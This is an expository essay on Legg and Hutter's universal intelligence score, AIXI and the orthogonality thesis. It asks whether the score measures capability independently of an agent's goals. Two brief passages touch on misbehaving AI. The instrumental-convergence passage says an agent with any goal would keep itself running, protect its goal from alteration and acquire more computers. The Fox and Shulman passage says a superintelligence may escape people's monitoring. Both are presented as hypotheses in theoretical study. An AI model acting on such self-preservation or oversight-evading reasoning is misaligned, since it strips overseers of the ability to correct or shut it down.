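# Universal Intelligence and the Separation of Capability from Goals

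## The intelligence score and the orthogonality thesis

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, achieves goals across all the environments a computer could simulate. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate goal. For example, a machine far more capable than any human might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Both ideas treat intelligence as the ability to get results, and writers on artificial intelligence have used the first to argue for the second. Their argument depends on whether an agent's capability is really independent of what it wants.

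### From a definition in words to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychology. They compared ten expert definitions of intelligence, including one by Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and found common elements. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something external. They tie intelligence to success, which presupposes a goal, but do not specify the goal. They also stress learning, which makes sense only if the individual does not fully know the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter summarized these elements in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

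Turning this sentence into mathematics requires exact definitions of its terms. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed, and an *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number that signals how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time and guessing none or two wins a quarter of the time each, so the best player always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

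Formally, the agent is a policy π, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule μ that takes the same history and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter put no condition on how the agent works internally, so π could be a learning program, an enormous table of stored answers or a person pressing keys. They set goals through rewards because many agents cannot follow instructions in words, just as animal trainers use food. The agent's task therefore depends on what the environment rewards.

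An agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward, V(π, μ), which is the sum of its rewards averaged over the random ways the interaction could go. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but a fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent needs to look, and whatever the limit, some task requires looking further. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and the balance between early and late rewards is built into each environment.

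The score, which they write with the Greek letter upsilon, adds up these results:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some program could calculate. This includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. Because there are infinitely many computable environments, they cannot all have the same weight, so each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string almost always has high complexity because no short program produces it. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition measures it on one fixed universal computer, the *reference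 machine*. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

Simple environments weigh more because Legg and Hutter wanted the score to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost anyone who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth, yet 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns will generally outscore one that expects contrived patterns. A complex environment can still be easy. For example, an environment with an intricate structure that gives full reward whatever the agent does gets a tiny weight,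 although no agent could fail in it.

This preference for simplicity is very strong. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the remaining few determines its score almost completely. A task that takes thousands of bits to describe barely affects the score, however much it matters to people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Legg and Hutter defend the principle with a story. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. At the thirteenth yes he pulls out a gun and shoots. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say no at that point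 and survive, but only by luck. The story is a good reason to judge agents by expected success rather than actual outcomes, but it does less to settle the disputed question of which environments should count most.

No computer can calculate Υ exactly. A search for the shortest program that describes an environment runs into shorter candidates that keep running, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, a tester could estimate an agent's score by running the agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for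 a program's running time.

### How the score orders agents

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to a series of simple agents to see whether it matches ordinary judgement. The weakest chooses its actions at random, and only an agent trying to do badly would score lower. It collects reward in environments where every action is rewarded, but it doesn't exploit even simple regularities, so its V is typically lower than other agents'.

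Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a harder case for intuition because it excelled at something people regard as a mark of intelligence. Its V in chess is very high, but chess is only one term in an infinite sum, and its weight is small because the rules take a fair number of bits to write down. In other environments Deep Blue's V is low because it can only play chess, so its total is very low. If someone changed the rules of the game, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

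A very crude learning program ranks above a specialized chess program. The learning program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose badly at chess, but it ranks higher because nearly every environment, simple or complex, contains some regularity that such a table can pick up, and simple environments receive most of the weight in the score.

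Small improvements to the learner raise its score further. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, which a version with a longer memory can learn but the crude learner cannot, because its table doesn't record the previous action. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down in the next round for a larger reward. With the rewards Legg and Hutter chose, a climb and a slide together earn more than five times as much as two rounds of rest. An agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb.

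Nobody can compute Υ, so Legg and Hutter argue for this order from the structure of its formula. This method works for agents as simple as these but soon fails for more complex ones. They leave open where humans would rank, but suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

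### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined some years before the score existed, has the highest score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it chooses an action. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions taken so far. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with each additional bit of length. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the total reward that would follow under each hypothesis, assuming it also chooses the best actions later, and takes the weighted average. It then performs the action with the highest average. AIXI learns only by eliminating the programs that each new observation rules out.

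Υ can also be written in a way that shows why no agent can score higher than AIXI. Υ(π) is the expected reward of agent π when it is placed in an environment drawn at random, with probability 2^(−K(μ)) for each environment μ, and isn't told which one it is in. (The weights add up to at most 1, and any remaining probability goes to an outcome with zero reward.) Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score in this form, as the agent's value in a weighted mixture of all environments, and they define AIXI as an agent with the greatest possible value in that mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest score by definition. This fits the score's history, since Legg and Hutter derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

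AIXI has the highest average score over the whole lottery, but it need not win in each environment. If the two coins in the guessing game always land heads, an agent that can only guess "two" will beat AIXI in the opening rounds, because AIXI has to learn that "two" is the right guess. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of present-day systems in *From AGI to ASI*. They say a specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tasks, but AIXI will eventually overtake it as the set grows broader.

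The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also holds only if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines that make zero reward forever very likely after any departure from some arbitrary policy. An AIXI that uses such a machine follows the policy as long as it expects a reward noticeably above zero from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing would not have this result. When the score uses a different reference machine, this AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

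AIXI can never run on a computer, since it depends on the same incomputable weights as the score, but computable agents can come as close to its score as one likes. In the version of the score that Leike and Hutter use, rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so an agent with a table of AIXI's moves for a long enough opening stretch would do almost as well as AIXI. The table is finite, though no general method exists for filling it in. Among more practical approximations, Hutter reports one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern artificial intelligence. They use the score, explicitly in a non-literal way, to give meaning to a scale that runs from human-level machines through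 *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, to AIXI at the far end.

### Bostrom's thesis

A scale of intelligence does not specify the goals of the agents on it. Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took up the question of what those goals might be because he thought people too readily attributed human motives to other kinds of mind. An alien species might care about food, injury or offspring because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom imagines machines whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the future, and remarks that it would be easier to build a machine with such an aim than one with human values.

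Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." Orthogonal means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. He explains that an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence.

Bostrom accepts some weak constraints on the thesis, which he thinks leave its main idea intact. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" also limit the thesis to what is possible, so it doesn't imply which goals real machines are likely to have. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might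 be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes this from rationality, which some philosophers use in a stricter sense, and illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, and it suits Bostrom's aim of working out what powerful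 systems would do, whether or not their conduct would count as reasonable.

The orthogonality thesis concerns *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake. *Instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, do depend on intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is better at recognising what would serve its ends. They also vary much less between agents. Bostrom notes that few people have any drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different aims all do it, since trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most aims. By the same reasoning, a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have grounds to keep itself running, protect its goal from alteration and acquire more computers, and so would a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Agents with quite different final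 goals may therefore behave alike for a long time.

An obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is good and be moved by that knowledge to do it. Bostrom first replies by drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief, even one about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, greater intelligence could give an agent many more true beliefs without changing its motives.

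Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not rest the thesis on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be able to become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how the two interact would not apply to it. Any one of these possibilities, if true, would be enough to answer the objection.

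The score seems to support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at reaching given ends, and Υ likewise adds up an agent's success regardless of what its goals are worth. An environment that rewards counting grains of sand and one that rewards curing patients are weighted only by their complexity, and AIXI, the agent with the maximum score, would pursue the reward in either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to *utility functions*, rules that assign a value to each possible history, provided they meet a continuity condition. The most intelligent agent anyone has defined can therefore serve many different ends, which may suggest that intelligence itself favours none of them. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, used AIXI in his own argument for the thesis.

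## What it means for the score to be independent of goals

A measure of intelligence that did not depend on goals would support the orthogonality thesis, but a measure can be independent of goals in three ways. Its formula may name no particular goal. It may average an agent's results over every computable rule for giving reward. Or it may measure how capable an agent is regardless of what that agent wants. Legg and Hutter's score is independent in the first two ways but not the third. It measures how much reward an agent collects, so an agent that wants something other than reward can get exactly what it wants and still score badly.

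### Goals as part of the environment

Hutter left the goal open for a practical reason. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced AIXI, he observes that designers usually don't know what a general system will have to achieve or in what environment. He offers AIXI as a formal solution to this "problem of unknown goal and environment".

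Legg and Hutter let the environment set the agent's goal through a reward signal. They also considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to a single goal. Because the environment sets the goal, the formula for their intelligence measure, Υ, contains no term for winning at chess, curing patients or any other particular goal. To give an agent a new task, a tester only has to specify a new environment.

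*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) explains that an environment includes the rules for rewarding the agent as well as whatever happens after each action. A single chessboard with a single opponent therefore yields many environments. One rewards winning, another rewards losing quickly, and another rewards every move that leaves the queen in a corner. The sum in the formula for Υ covers all of them, including those with pointless goals.

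### The goal that the score assumes

The reward rule changes from one environment to the next, but the agent's task of collecting reward stays the same. Legg and Hutter state that the agent's goal is simply to maximise reward, so "in a sense its goal is fixed." They compare the agent to an animal in training, such as a dog. In a narrow sense the dog always wants another treat, but in a broader sense its goal changes with the trick that earns the treat.

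Schaul and colleagues make the same assumption "for practicality". They accept that some intelligence might be purely contemplative, but they cannot think of a way to measure it in an agent with no goal-driven behaviour. Legg and Hutter also say that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. These are good reasons for requiring an agent to have some goal, but they do not explain why the goal should be reward.

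An agent can maximise something other than reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a general agent that maximises a utility function u(h), where h is the history of the agent's interaction with its environment, and obtains AIXI by setting u(h) equal to the latest reward. If u(h) were instead the number of paperclips observed so far, the agent would have a different goal but use the same methods of prediction and planning. Its Υ score would still be based on the reward it collected.

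In a small example, an agent chooses left or right in each of two rounds. In environment L, each choice of left earns 1/2 and each choice of right earns nothing. In environment R, the rewards are reversed. The agent does not know which environment it is in. The two environments have equal weight, so an agent's score is the average of its totals in L and R.

A *reward-follower* is an agent that works for whatever its environment rewards. Suppose a reward-follower goes left first and switches sides if this earns nothing. In L it goes left twice and earns 1. In R it earns nothing in the first round, switches, and earns 1/2 in the second. Its score is 0.75. No agent can score higher, because the first choice is a guess that earns 1/4 on average and the second can earn at most 1/2.

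A *fixed-goal agent* pursues one built-in goal whether or not the environment rewards it. Suppose its goal is to go left. It goes left twice in each environment, earning 1 in L and nothing in R, so its score is 0.5. An agent that chooses at random also has an expected score of 0.5. Yet the fixed-goal agent achieves its own goal perfectly, since it goes left at every opportunity.

A third agent avoids reward. It goes left first and switches only if left is rewarded, so it scores 1/2 in L and 0 in R. Its overall score of 0.25 is the lowest possible in this example. It learns as much as the reward-follower, because both use the first round to find out which side is rewarded, but it then chooses the unrewarded side.

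| Agent | Total in L | Total in R | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-follower that starts left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward-follower that starts right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Agent that only wants to go left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent that chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that avoids reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The same thing happens in the full score. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. The agent with the lowest possible score, which they call AIXI's twin sister, plans as thoroughly as AIXI but aims for the least reward. A low score can therefore mean an agent lacks ability, or that it uses its ability for something other than reward.

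We can't infer an agent's final goal from a high score either. An agent that cares only about planting trees, and can exchange its reward for seedlings after the two rounds, would start left, switch if it got no reward, and score 0.75. Similarly, some students work hard in an examination only because they want a job. Υ depends only on an agent's policy, so any two agents that would act alike after every possible history have the same score, however different their reasons. This is one reason it is hard to infer a goal from behaviour.

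The tree-planting agent has a reason to collect reward only if it believes that reward will help it plant trees. To score highly on the whole sum, and not just in one game, it must believe this in most of the heavily weighted environments. It might do so if it believed that it was taking a test and that its testers would give high scorers more resources. An agent whose final goal is something other than reward can therefore have a high Υ, but only if it believes that reward serves that goal.

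The Legg–Hutter score measures how well an agent collects reward, which is not necessarily how well it gets what it wants. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent with a higher score should have more control over the aspects of its environment that relate to its goals. If two agents with very different scores had conflicting goals in a shared environment, the higher scorer should generally succeed. This assumes that agents pursue their own goals as skillfully as they collect reward. The assumption is plausible for agents that seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it fails for a highly capable agent that ignores reward. Such an agent could score no better than chance and still defeat a high scorer in a contest over the one thing it cares about.

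A tester could try to avoid this problem by scoring each agent on its own goal, but that would favour agents whose goals are easy to satisfy. The agent that only wants to go left would earn full marks in both environments, but so would an agent content with whatever happened, or a stone whose supposed goal was to lie still. The tester would also have to know in advance what each agent wanted. Measuring every agent by reward has the advantage of giving Legg and Hutter a common standard, but that standard suits only agents that have some reason to collect reward.

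### How the weights favour some goals

An average over all reward rules can still favor some rules over others, which affects even the scores of reward-followers. Suppose that L now has a weight of 0.9 and R a weight of 0.1. In L, the reward-follower that starts right earns nothing from its first choice and 1/2 from its second, while in R it earns 1. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The agent that only wants to go left scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With equal weights the reward-follower led by 0.75 to 0.5, so the new weights reverse the order although neither agent has changed. A reward-follower that starts left scores highest, at 0.95, because its first choice earns the full reward in L, which has the larger weight.

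In Υ, the weights come from program length, and a small difference in length is enough to produce such a reversal. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a ratio of nine to one takes a difference of just over three bits. If R's program is one bit longer than L's, the agent that only wants to go left scores the same as the reward-follower that starts by going right, and it scores higher if the difference is any larger.

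The shortest program for an environment has to describe the reward rule as well as the world, so complicated goals tend to make it longer. A rule that rewards every left turn takes very few bits to write down, while one that rewards a patient's recovery takes many more because the program has to specify what counts as a patient and a recovery. If the medical rule makes the program twenty bits longer than the left-turn rule does in an otherwise identical world, the medical environment has about a millionth of the weight of the other.

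Equal weights would not solve the problem. As Schaul and colleagues note, no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite list, so some environments must have more weight than others. Even when the list is finite, equal weights can make the score useless. Suppose the rewarded side may change between the two rounds, which gives four possible reward rules: left then left, left then right, right then left, and right then right. If all four have equal weight, the first round carries no information about the second, so the reward-follower gains nothing by learning and every agent scores exactly 0.5.

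This is a small instance of the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which, roughly, no method does better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter report that the researcher Bruce Edmonds, among others, took the theorem to show that universal intelligence is impossible. They correctly reply that the theorem does not apply, because Υ does not weight environments uniformly. But this means the score can rank agents only because it gives more weight to some reward rules than others, so that weighting needs a justification.

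Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object that people differ enormously over what "simplicity" means, and that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, simplicity and complexity exist together throughout the universe, as when elementary particles form galaxies and individual people form firms. They also cite recent work in learning theory that defends a preference for simple hypotheses as a good way to learn, without assuming that the truth is simple.

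Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to it. The complaint about foundations is harder to answer, especially for goals. In the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski prefer, the decision maker first specifies what counts as welfare and is uncertain only about the state of the world. In Υ, the reward rule is part of the environment, so a principle for choosing between hypotheses about the world also determines how much each goal counts. An agent that doesn't know what its tester rewards may reasonably try simple guesses first, but that doesn't make success at simple goals better evidence of intelligence than success at complicated ones.

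### The reference machine

The choice of reference machine also affects these weights. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens an environment's shortest program by no more than the length of the translator. This difference is small relative to the length of a very complex environment's program, but the weights depend on the absolute number of bits, so a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents.

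Which goals count as simple depends on the reference machine, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) emphasises that no universal computer is the standard one. If the machine resembles the programming language Lisp, environments that can be described compactly in terms of lists receive more weight, and a designer who wanted to raise an agent's score would do best to work on those. If it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with a logical structure receive more weight. A more elaborate machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would make the weighting better reflect the problems that agents meet in the real world.

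For their own tests, Legg and Veness chose a minimal language with eight basic instructions and added one that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random, ran each one as an environment, and took the first symbol it wrote in each round as the reward. The "goals" in this test were therefore whatever short random programs happened to reward. Such a test can show whether an agent detects simple patterns, but it includes few of the goals people have.

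*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, because it might reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. A tester who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Deep Blue, which scores very low on the general measure, could then score very high. But this choice also puts a goal back into the score, because the score then mainly measures chess, even though the formula still does not mention it.

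Leike and Hutter showed that the reference machines that can trap AIXI in an arbitrary policy can also distort the score. With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score as close to the maximum as one likes. This holds for "do nothing", for the agent that only wants to go left, and for any computable machine that makes paperclips without regard to reward. A reference machine can also make AIXI score close to zero, while agents that begin differently score close to 1, by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever.

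Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their bad cases for AIXI unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested excluding such machines by limiting the complexity of the reference machine. This would exclude only some of them. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the length of a machine's description depends mainly on that of the policy it favours, so a machine that favours a complicated policy may itself be complicated. But a fairly simple machine can favour a short policy such as "do nothing" or "always go left". A limit on complexity also requires a second machine on which to measure the first, and choosing that machine raises the same question again. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to find a natural machine without making such a choice. It compared machines by how short a program each needs to imitate the others, and it failed because the calculation never converges.

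More generally, Legg and Hutter expect that changing from one simple reference machine to another will make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent machines that can deal with many kinds of environment. The left-right example supports this if it runs for longer. Suppose there are ten rounds, each worth 1/10, and L and R still have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The reward-follower that starts right now loses only one round in L, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91, which beats the 0.9 of the agent that only wants to go left. With a hundred rounds it scores 0.991. The more rounds there are, the less an unlucky first guess lowers a learner's score.

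The reply depends on mistakes being recoverable. In Leike and Hutter's environment, the first action decides everything, so AIXI has no chance to learn from it. Legg and Veness give a more careful version of the reply, writing that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if testers first let them train on sample environments. Training would teach the reward-follower in the example that L is more common than R, so it would start left and score 0.95 in the two-round version. For more limited agents, Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters and can cause serious problems in the worst case.

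Longer tests and training don't change the score of an agent with a fixed goal. The agent that only wants to go left scores 0.9 after two rounds or a thousand, trained or not, because its score is the weight of the environment that rewards going left. With equal weights it scores 0.5, and if R had the weight of 0.9 it would score 0.1. Legg and Hutter's reply gives some reason to think that the weighting matters little for capable agents that follow reward, but no reason to think the same of capable agents with other goals.

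### Rewards and punishments

One way to reduce the bias is to require the reference machine to treat each reward rule and its opposite alike. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards to be negative as well as positive, so that an environment can punish an agent. Every environment then has a mirror image in which the sign of every reward is reversed. They describe how to modify a reference machine so that an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity. Every program for the modified machine starts with either POS, which leaves the rewards unchanged, or NEG, which reverses their signs. Swapping the keyword therefore turns a program for any environment into a program of equal length for its mirror image. Legg and Veness had used the same device in their test, where the first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the rewards.

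If the unrewarded side in the left-right example gives −1/2 instead of 0, L and R become mirror images. A symmetric machine must then give them equal weight, so the nine-to-one ratio cannot arise. The reward-follower that starts left gets 1 in L. In R it loses 1/2 and then gains 1/2, for a total of 0, so its score is 0.5. The agent whose only goal is to go left gets 1 in L and −1 in R, so it scores 0. The agent that avoids reward scores −0.5.

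An agent also has a mirror image, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that on a symmetric machine an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores, so if one scores 0.3, the other scores −0.3. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, since reversing the rewards doesn't change what it does. Its score must therefore be zero, the only number equal to its own negative.

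This result covers not only agents that repeat one action or choose at random, but also agents that ignore rewards while attending closely to everything else they observe. A machine that explored its surroundings, made long-range plans and filled warehouses with paperclips would score exactly zero if its behaviour never depended on reward, the same score as a machine that pressed one button forever. Symmetry removes luck from the fixed-goal agent's score, because every environment that happens to reward its behaviour has a counterpart that penalises the same behaviour equally. But the resulting score does not measure the agent's skill at pursuing its own goal.

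Alexander and Hutter also discuss taking the absolute value of the score, so that −0.5 would count as 0.5. They compare an agent with a very negative score to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right, so one might assume the person did it on purpose. They remark that the absolute value would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, because it gives credit to an agent that seeks punishment. They decline to choose between the two versions. In their view, the ordinary score measures performance, and the absolute value measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

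The absolute value is only slightly better at measuring an agent's capability independently of its goals. In the left-right example, the agent that avoids reward and the agent that follows it both score 0.5, but the agent that only wants to go left still scores 0. The absolute value only reflects skill at gaining reward or punishment, so an agent that cares about neither gets no credit for its skill.

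Symmetry also leaves most of the weighting over goals in place. It gives winning and losing at chess equal weight, but it does not determine how much weight chess gets relative to medicine. Alexander and Hutter show that a similar technique produces machines on which renaming the actions does not change an environment's weight. Such a machine would give left and right equal weight even without punishments. These methods remove particular biases between goals that are variants of each other, but the preference for goals with short descriptions remains.

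### Explicit weights on goals

Another approach is to separate goals from environments and give goals their own weights. Legg and Hutter mention a framework in which a goal system, separate from the agent and the environment, interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They consider this more accurate because the universe contains no rewards for particular agents, but they make the goal system part of the environment for simplicity.

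Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, built a measure that keeps goals and environments apart. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted to capture the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with specialisation to particular environments and goals. The measure, which he sets out again in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), defines a goal g as a function that assigns a reward to each history. It gives each environment μ a weight ν(μ), and each goal a weight γ(g, μ) that can depend on the environment. Apart from a term that selects a suitable length of time for each goal, the score is

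Π(π) = Σ_μ Σ_g ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

where V(π, μ, g) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ when its goal is g. Goertzel does not require the weights to follow simplicity. They could instead reflect how often a goal occurs in practice or how much it matters to the people who use the measure.

Agents also receive the goal as an input, so they don't have to discover it from their rewards. This removes a complication that Legg and Hutter acknowledge in reward-based tests, which mix an agent's ability to do a task with its ability to work out what the task is. In the left-right example, the reward-follower scored 0.75 instead of 1 only because it had to guess its first choice. On Goertzel's measure, L and R become a single environment with two possible goals. An agent that is given the goal at the start and pursues it scores 1, whatever the goals' weights.

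The agent that only wants to go left does so whatever goal it is given, so its score equals the weight on the goal of going left. Goertzel's measure therefore makes the weighting over goals visible and open to argument, but it still tests how well an agent serves the goals it receives. A tester could give this agent a score of 1 by putting all the weight on going left. Doing the same for every agent would require different weights for each, and the scores would no longer be comparable.

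## The argument from AIXI to intelligent agents with any goal

Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis relies on the ideal agent AIXI, which plans equally well for any reward its environment offers. From this, Armstrong infers that a highly intelligent agent could have any final goal. Legg and Hutter's score cannot show this by itself, because it measures how well an agent serves the goals it receives.

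Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, had earlier argued by elimination. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine kinder to people. Kindness might benefit the machine, the machine might have a lasting kind disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless designers deliberately provide for them. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox explained that the first route depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence. This argument removes some reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be kind, but a critic could always propose another route. Armstrong's argument is more direct and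 covers goals of every sort.

### The premises

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), takes "intelligence" to mean efficiency, an agent's ability to achieve its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. He defends a restricted form of Bostrom's thesis, which says only that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. His argument has five steps:

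1. A designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, which pays the agent for bringing about the states of the world that the goal favours.
2. In theory, AIXI is the most successful reward maximiser, whatever earns the reward.
3. Therefore, for any measurable goal, a maximally capable agent that pursues it exists in theory.
4. An ideal agent with that goal could design the most effective agent for it that our world allows.
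5. Therefore, for any measurable goal, a highly capable agent that pursues it could exist in our world.

For the second step, Armstrong cites Hutter's chapter *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which ranks one policy above another if its expected reward is higher in every circumstance. As with Υ, AIXI ranks first by definition, but only on average over all environments.

Armstrong also describes an ideal agent that does not depend on Hutter's mathematics. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics and calculates future events. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. The supercomputer does all the difficult thinking and could do the same for an agent with a different goal.

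### AIXI with a utility function

An earlier draft of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*, stated the premises differently. It treated every goal as a utility function to maximise, said that AIXI's method works for any utility function, and concluded that the thesis "seems trivially true" for ideal agents. The published version replaces utility functions with reward signals and drops the word "trivially". The draft's second premise was not true of AIXI as Hutter had defined it, but something close to it is true of the extended AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

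Suppose an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and a utility function u over complete histories h. The value of a policy π is then

V_u(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) E[u(h)]

where E[u(h)] is the average of u over the histories that could arise when π acts in environment μ. The weights are the same as in Υ, and only the quantity that the agent maximises has changed. The result is that if u is continuous, some policy has the highest possible V_u. (Some programs in the mixture stop producing observations after a while, so u must also assign values to histories that break off.)

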